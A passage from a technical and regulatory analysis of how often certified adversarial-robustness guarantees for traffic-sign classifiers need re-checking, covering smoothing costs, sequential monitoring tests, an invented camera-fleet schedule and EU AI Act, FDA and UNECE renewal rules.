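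The answer reverses if the operator rents the model through an online interface. At a tenth of a cent per prediction, smoothing 600 images with 100,000 noisy copies each would cost $60,000. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that most of those copies are unnecessary when the question is only whether an image reaches a given radius. The winning label's share has to exceed a known threshold, so the program can stop once the votes establish whether it does. One version updates its bounds only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on copies, and allows the k-th update an error of α/(k(k + 1)), which keeps the overall error within its limit α however long the sampling continues. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, this kind of procedure needed between 531 and 635 predictions per image on average, which would reduce the $60,000 to less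 than $400.

Other methods reduce computation further by weakening the guarantee. In the ImageNet experiment in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), smoothing used 2,000 predictions per image and certified 70% of images at radius 0.14. The paper's substitute used one prediction for the certificate, plus 50 to choose the label, and certified 56%. It guarantees only that, on average over many inputs, at most 5% will be approved with an answer that an attacker has changed. The operator sets the approval threshold using unlabelled calibration images, which must come from the same source as the clean images in deployment.

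Changes in scenes affect the schedule because the lower-compute certificate's 5% limit may fail as soon as they happen, while an ordinary smoothing certificate for a foggy image is valid even if the operator has never seen fog before. Like the lower-compute certificate, *RRISE* depends on calibration images. It also trains a second network to predict the votes, and that network must be retrained whenever the main model is updated. Each training run uses about as much compute as the network saves over 100,000 images. A camera that certifies one image a second passes 100,000 in 28 hours, so retraining is a problem only for systems that update constantly or see few images.

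After an update, the operator can reuse the old test images and their labels if the new model wasn't trained on them. This makes the comparison more sensitive because both models are tested on the same images. If 8% of the images lose their certificates and 3% gain one, about 270 images are enough to detect the five-point net fall in the share certified. Incremental certification can also reduce the computation.

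In these examples, labels and computation each cost far less than $50,000. A full check costs that much only if it includes work such as collecting photographs from every region, printing and mounting attack stickers, hiring people to design new attacks, and writing up the results. The check is therefore worth splitting. If a digital check on fresh images costs $1,000, the formula gives an interval of 16 days for the lapses it can find.

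A sample larger than the minimum is also worth its cost. With 80% power, each check misses one lapse in five, which continues until a later check catches it, so the average lapse lasts 0.75T instead of 0.5T and the best interval for the full check drops from 3.8 to 3.1 months. Adding 600 labels for $300 raises the power to 97% and the best interval to 3.7 months.

An operator who wants a separate guarantee for every region or sign class needs many more labelled examples. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many for systems that answer only when they are confident and must be right at least 90% of the time. If the true error rate is 5%, one group needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of obtaining its certificate, and each of fifty groups needs 450. At 9%, just under the 10% limit, each of the fifty needs 13,407. Splitting the fleet into regions is therefore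 practical only if the system performs somewhat better than the guarantee requires.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

The sample sizes above assume a single test, run at a time fixed in advance. A monitoring system repeats the test every day or week, and each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. With a separate test at the 5% significance level every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

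*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a monitoring method that uses bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. The operator first computes an upper bound on the model's original error rate from a labelled test set. As labelled live images arrive, the program updates a lower bound on the current error rate, and it raises an alarm when this exceeds the original upper bound plus a tolerance chosen in advance. If the true increase stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most, say, 5%, even if the operator checks after every image indefinitely. Labels may arrive late, and changes in the images that don't raise the error rate don't count as evidence.

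The "error" can be any bounded loss, so an operator could count every image that is not both correctly classified and certified. For the traffic-sign network, 40% of the 2,000 test images failed this way. A simple bound at 97.5% confidence puts U at 43%, and a tolerance of two points raises the threshold to 45%. A fall in certified accuracy from 60% to 55% raises the failure rate to exactly 45%, so this monitor would probably never report it. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds, and a larger original test set would also help.

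Old data can also hide a new problem, because if conditions keep changing, the guarantee concerns the average error since monitoring began. If accuracy fell suddenly to 55% after a year at 60%, it would take another year for the average accuracy to drop by 2.5 points. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, but the operator controls the average time between them.

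An alarm system collects evidence of trouble, so its silence could mean either that all is well or that it has too little data. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* instead collects evidence that the risk is low. In its simplest example, an evidence score starts at 1. Each observation without a violation multiplies the score by 1.05, and each violation multiplies it by 0.55. If violations occur at least 10% of the time, the average multiplier is at most 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 therefore supports the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 10%. This takes 62 observations if none is a violation, and each violation adds about 12 to the number of clean observations required.

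The same calculation works for the camera fleet. To show that certified accuracy is still above 55% when it is really 60%, the operator can multiply the running total by 1.09 for each certified image and by 0.89 for each of the others. The total takes about 600 labelled images on average to reach 20, the same number as the one-off test, but the operator can stop early if the results are clear.

A certificate of this kind shows only that the risk was below the limit at some moment during the test. The risk can rise above the limit again, as it did for one certified margin in the paper's example with simulated share prices. The method therefore starts new tests on a schedule and divides the permitted 5% chance of error among them, giving later tests smaller shares. With the multipliers from the example, the first test would need 76 clean observations and the twelfth would need 168. The requirement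 grows slowly enough that an operator could keep renewing the certificate for years.

### Late alarms and false alarms

A valid test can still detect a shift too slowly to help. Priye and colleagues simulated a shift in a system that sorts written requests by purpose. They turned a small share of its confident, correct answers into errors. Their monitor tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints and had labels for 5% of the traffic. When the shift was 2.5%, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

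The small number of labels may partly explain this. If the 2,000 probes were requests, only about 100 had labels, and a 2.5% shift adds two or three errors to 100 answers. The incoming requests hadn't changed, so comparing new inputs with old ones would not have revealed the shift. The experiment concerned text and ordinary errors, and a vision monitor could do better or worse. Still, it shows that an operator should calculate an alarm's expected delay before relying on it.

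Slow changes are even harder to handle. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) reports that, in simulations with CIFAR-10 images, detection and recovery each took about a quarter longer for a slow drift than for a sudden one.

Lowering the alarm threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits how fairly clinical risk models treat different groups of patients, tested this trade-off in 48 simulated runs. The most sensitive setting caught 41 of the 48 shifts, with one false alarm per 10 monitoring periods on average. The least sensitive setting caught 38, with one false alarm per 52 periods, and took about 1.4 periods longer to detect the shifts it caught.

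If a camera operator had a monitor with these properties, each period lasted a week, and every alarm led to a $50,000 check, the sensitive setting would cost about $210,000 a year more in false alarms. With one lapse every two years, its earlier warnings would save less than $40,000. The less sensitive setting is therefore better, unless a cheap digital check can filter out the false alarms first.

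Where alarms work, acting on them can cost less than following a fixed calendar. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared the two over nine yearly periods, assigning 5 cost units to retraining a model and 1 to recalibrating it. Retraining every year cost 45 units. Acting only on signs of drift cost 12, according to the paper, although the one retraining and two recalibrations it lists add up to 7. Yearly retraining gave slightly better predictions, scoring 0.661 against 0.641, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison covered ordinary predictions with no attacker, and it gives no evidence that drift would reveal a loss of robustness.

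### Attacks that have not happened yet

Operators learn little about future attacks from monitoring ordinary traffic. If a camera has processed 100,000 frames and none contained an adversarial patch, those frames can't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes a similar point about accident records, which can be clean because of limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

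Collecting more past frames doesn't let a monitor detect a new kind of attack before it appears. If two cities have identical traffic and cameras until tonight, and somebody puts up a new kind of sticker in one of them tomorrow, a monitor that sees only past frames gives the same reading tonight in both. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) accounts for this limit in its design for automatically revising formal rules for software. A drift alarm starts the search for a better rule, but only a separate test can show that the new rule works. Likewise, a drift alarm is a reason to re-certify a camera system, but the end of the alarm is not a reason to renew its certificate.

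A fall in certified accuracy on labelled live frames gives warning before the first attack, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack in the certified set, including attacks nobody has tried. It gives no warning about attacks outside that set, such as two stickers, a larger sticker or a laser.

For those, the operator has to create the attacks by printing the stickers and photographing them, because attacked images hardly ever occur in routine data. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) illustrates the value of such direct tests with simulated teams that release changes to language-model systems based on offline scores. At some point, the scores stopped predicting real results for the changes that passed. Running the real experiment anyway on 40% of those changes detected the problem in 96% of simulated runs. A sequential monitor that relied on the teams'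 routine experiments detected it in only 1.7%, because the problem was confined to changes that normally skipped the experiment.

### A schedule for an invented camera fleet

For example, 400 traffic cameras might share one sign classifier, which is defended with masks and has a certified accuracy of 60%. The vendor updates the software every quarter. As before, a full check costs $50,000, relying on a lapsed certificate costs $2 million a year, and certificates lapse 0.5 times a year.

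Suppose further that 0.3 of those lapses a year come with updates, 0.1 with other known events and 0.1 without any known cause. Checks after events catch 80% of the 0.4 lapses a year that events cause, leaving 0.08. The fixed interval then has to cover those and the 0.1 of unknown cause, a total of 0.18 a year. The formula gives an interval of 6.3 months, which the operator rounds to six.

| Trigger | What the operator does | Deadline | Yearly cost |
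|---|---|---|---|
| Software update (four a year) | Certifies the 2,000 stored test images on the camera's own chip and tries a collection of old attack stickers | Before release | $20,000 |
| New camera, region, sign design or published attack (two a year) | Certifies 600 fresh labelled images, or runs the new attack and prints it if it works | Before installation, or two weeks after publication | $20,000 |
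| Alarm | Compares the weights with their fingerprint daily, and certifies one labelled frame from each of 150 random cameras weekly | Investigation within a week | $25,000 |
| Six months since the last full check | Collects fresh images from every region, commissions new physical attacks and reconsiders the certified set | Fixed, undisclosed date | $100,000 |
| Loss from lapses not yet found | | | $90,000 |

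The total is $255,000, about a fifth less than the $316,000 for the best fixed interval alone. The saving would disappear if the event checks caught only half of the lapses that events cause, because the total would then be about $315,000.

The $90,000 excludes any benefit from the weekly frames. With 150 labels a week, the monitor should detect a fall from 60% to 55% in about four weeks, if the original 60% is accurate. The half-yearly check would take 13 weeks on average. If all the lapses of unknown cause were of this kind, the monitor would save another $35,000 a year. With 50 labels a week, it would need about 12 weeks, almost as long as the half-yearly check, and the other 100 labels cost only $50 a week.

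Every trigger needs a named person with the authority to act and a response agreed in advance. If an update fails its check, the operator can keep or restore the old weights, and the old certificate applies again because its theorem still holds for them. Restoring the old weights doesn't help against a new kind of attack or a change in the scenes. Re-certification may also fail to produce a usable guarantee. When Priye and colleagues increased their simulated shift to 10%, recalibration on fresh labels could not certify any answers. In such cases, the operator needs a way to run the junctions without the classifier until a new model passes, such as sending doubtful signs to a person or relying on a stored map of the signs.

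## What the law requires about renewal

No law obliges an operator to follow a schedule like the one for the 400 traffic cameras. Laws on AI and on vehicles set renewal dates for a different kind of certificate, the certificate of conformity, in which an independent body confirms that a product, or the company behind it, met a list of legal requirements. This certificate expires on a printed date, and the body that issued it can withdraw it. A robustness certificate has no expiry date and nobody can withdraw it, but it lapses as soon as the model's weights change. A camera can therefore have a valid certificate of conformity after all its robustness certificates have lapsed.

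The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier AI systems, requires some companies to obtain certificates of conformity, but it doesn't require anyone to obtain a robustness certificate.

### Robustness in the AI Act

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must guard against attacks that include adversarial examples, where appropriate. But the article sets no radius, patch size or minimum certified accuracy. A provider could submit robustness proofs as evidence, or only the results of failed attacks.

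Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness that the provider tested and users can expect. A provider that writes "60% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2.4% of the image" gives readers a figure to check after an update. If the instructions describe robustness only in general terms, it is much harder to show that an update has reduced it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. One amendment lets providers meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The amendment may change which document covers adversarial examples, but it still doesn't require a proof of robustness.

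### Which vision systems need a notified body

A notified body is an organisation that a government has designated to assess products independently. Whether a vision system needs this assessment depends on its use. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, and Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a biometric system, such as a camera that identifies people by their faces, must use a notified body to assess it unless the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, which are technical standards with a recognised legal effect. A provider that has applied them can choose to assess the system itself. For all other uses in Annex III, including safety components in the management of road traffic, the provider does its own assessment. If the classifier in the 400 junction cameras counts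 as such a component, its vendor will have no certificate from a notified body to renew.

| Vision system | Who assesses it | Longest certificate | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face identification, harmonised standards not fully applied | Notified body | 4 years | 2 December 2027 |
| Face identification, standards fully applied | Provider or notified body | 4 years, if a notified body issues one | 2 December 2027 |
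| Safety component in road-traffic management | Provider | None | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk medical-scan software | Notified body, under medical-device law | 5 years | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety camera on a factory machine | Depends on machinery law | Outside these articles | 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
| Sign recognition in a car | Vehicle approval authority | Outside these articles | Set by vehicle law |

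The high-risk duties would probably not apply to the camera that inspects bottle caps. The Omnibus excludes a system from the definition of a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The European Union postponed the dates in the table because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the bodies needed for assessments. As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements don't yet apply to any of these systems.

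Most road vehicles fall outside Articles 15, 43 and 44 of the AI Act because the laws on vehicle approval are in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B. The EU intends to write equivalent requirements into the product laws. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

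### Expiry, renewal and substantial modification

The European Commission's *Article 44* allows a notified body to issue certificates for up to five years for Annex I systems and up to four years for Annex III systems. The body can extend a certificate by up to the same period each time, but must re-assess the system for each extension. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline.

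A change to the system can also end the period early. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", whether a notified body or the provider did the first one. The Act defines this as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Moving a classifier to a different chip could also count if it affected compliance.

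For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43(4). This exemption may not cover a model that the vendor retrains in the laboratory and updates with new weights every quarter, because the model doesn't learn by itself after sale. However, the general definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes of any kind. On that reading, the vendor could release every quarterly update without a new assessment if the original documents described the retraining.

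An operator that makes a substantial modification, for instance by fine-tuning a vendor's high-risk model on local signs, can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must now share its technical documentation and known failure modes with such an operator, and give it targeted access for testing and validation. This could give the operator the access it needs to re-certify the model.

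A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the high-risk duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives other providers a reason to leave old designs alone. An unchanged model keeps its robustness certificates and its weaknesses, and a provider may hesitate to fix a weakness if the repair would trigger the full set of duties.

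### Changes approved in advance

A plan for future changes can reduce the number of new assessments, but much depends on what the plan requires of each new version. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that providers have a strategic choice about how many changes to include in the first assessment. The more they include, the fewer later changes will require another one. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised the series that includes this report.

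CERRE also shows how a planned change to one system can cause problems in another. In its hypothetical hospital, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan, which slightly changes what the risk scores mean. The alarm system may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it, and possibly neither system will need a new assessment.

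The same could happen in a camera that uses one model to find a sign and another to read it. If an update makes the first model crop signs more tightly, the second model's certificates still hold for the old crops, but its certified accuracy on the new ones may be lower. A change plan for the first model should therefore include a test of both models together.

The United States has a more explicit system for medical devices. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and the guidance recommends three parts:

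- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a scan-reading model on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the model still detects at least 92% of tumours in a fixed test set. If a new version detects only 90%, the plan doesn't authorise its release. FDA clearances have no general expiry date, so this system controls changes without requiring renewal every few years.

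Le and Cao found that networks with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in certified robustness, so a threshold for detection alone would not protect robustness. A manufacturer concerned about attacks could add a minimum certified accuracy to its acceptance criteria. The permitted weight ranges of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues are a mathematical version of the same idea, but an FDA plan relies on testing each new version.

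### Certificates for car makers

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the international forum that writes many of the technical rules for vehicles. In countries that apply these rules, an authority approves a vehicle type, and the manufacturer can then sell any number of vehicles of that type.

UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and an approval for each vehicle type. The certificate is valid for up to three years, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a similar certificate for how a manufacturer manages software updates. It also lasts three years, according to *UNECE automotive cybersecurity compliance requirements*, from the testing company UL. The manufacturer uses identification numbers to track the software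 that matters for approval.

Both certificates cover the manufacturer's procedures. An auditor can confirm that a company identifies threats, tests its updates and keeps records without measuring how many signs its next model reads correctly under attack. Renewing either certificate after three years therefore doesn't renew a robustness guarantee for any model.

One regulation does take ageing equipment into account. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that help a driver steer and control speed, defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise an object, with an allowance for sensor wear over the vehicle's lifetime. A manufacturer that measured detection only with a new, clean camera would not meet this definition. The allowance helps with premise 3, that live images resemble the test images, but not with attacks.

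### The new regulation on automated driving

UN Regulation No. 185 is for vehicles that drive themselves. The UN forum adopted it at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections, so the regulation is still legally a draft in December 2026. It will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the session.

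The regulation places three main requirements on manufacturers. They must have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life. They must present a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After sale, they must monitor the vehicles and report significant events to the authorities.

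Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that these elements matter more in the regulation than strict test methods with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore use a robustness certificate as evidence in a safety case. For example, it might claim that one small sticker can't make the car misread a speed limit, and support the claim with certified accuracy against patches of that size. The safety case would need new evidence whenever the sign classifier changed.

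How authorities should handle frequent changes to AI models is still under discussion. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers set up an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and change control. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), one aim of the proposal is to avoid the "re-approval of model updates". Avoiding re-approval would let manufacturers fix weaknesses sooner, but authorities would rely even more on procedures. This trade-off would be reasonable only if the procedures included a robustness test that an update could fail. Official guidance on interpreting the regulation is also unfinished, and may be adopted in March 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

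Monitoring vehicles on the road will probably reveal some kinds of failure much better than others. In October, the European Commission told the drafting group about tests of two measures of crash risk, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measures scored 0.88 and 0.83 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving. They could help detect a car that brakes too late, but not one whose sign classifier has become easier to fool, because that car drives normally until somebody attacks it.

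*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles in certain uses, such as shuttles in a fixed area. Its definition of operational safety covers missed detections, fog, shadows and foreseeable misuse by other road users, but does not mention deliberate alterations to road signs. An authority could treat a sticker on a sign as foreseeable misuse, but a manufacturer could argue that the definition does not cover a vandal on foot.

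### International standards for robustness

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from two international standards organisations, comes closer to describing robustness certificates than any of these laws. The first part, published in 2021, is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess neural networks. The second part, from 2023, is a methodology for formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The user defines a set of inputs and a property that the network should have on all of them, such as giving the same answer. A robustness certificate has the same structure, with a certified set of inputs and a theorem about it.

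The series describes how to assess robustness, but it doesn't set a minimum radius, a required certified accuracy or a renewal date. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Under the AI Act, a standard gives providers a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has published a reference to it as a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal. Buyers can require an assessment before then. A city ordering cameras, for example, could require an assessment under the second part of the series, set the patch size and minimum certified accuracy, and require the vendor to repeat the assessment for every update.

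### Long certificates and frequent updates

We found no public count of how often vendors replace the models in cameras and cars, so the table uses the invented camera fleet. That fleet gets four updates a year, and its robustness certificate lapses 0.5 times a year.

| Legal certificate | Longest period | Updates in that time | Chance that the robustness certificate has not lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
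| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | 3 years | 12 | 22% |
| AI Act, Annex III | 4 years | 16 | 14% |
| AI Act, Annex I | 5 years | 20 | 8% |

These periods would be far too long if renewal were the only check. Checking the fleet every five years would be cheapest, by the cost formula for fixed intervals, only if a lapse cost $8,000 a year instead of $2 million.

The law also requires checks between renewals. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, and notified bodies periodically audit the providers they have certified. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to report on their security monitoring at least once a year. Long periods between renewals save money and give buyers and sellers some certainty. The best argument for them is that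 if every update needed a full outside assessment, a vendor might have to leave a known weakness in place for months while waiting for approval.

The duties that apply between renewals are poorly suited to detecting a loss of robustness, which weakens this argument. Performance data from ordinary traffic contain hardly any attacks, and incidents are reported only after harm has occurred. The rule on substantial modification depends on whether a change affects compliance, which is hard to judge when the law requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. A provider could retrain a model, find the same accuracy as before and conclude in good faith that the change was not substantial, even if most of the model's robustness certificates could no longer be renewed.

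Even a one-year certificate would span four quarterly updates, so shorter periods would not solve this. It would help more if the technical documentation specified a certified set and a minimum certified accuracy, and every update had to meet them before release. In the invented fleet, that check costs about $5,000 per update, including trials with old attack stickers. The Commission could recommend this check in the guidance on monitoring plans that it must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.
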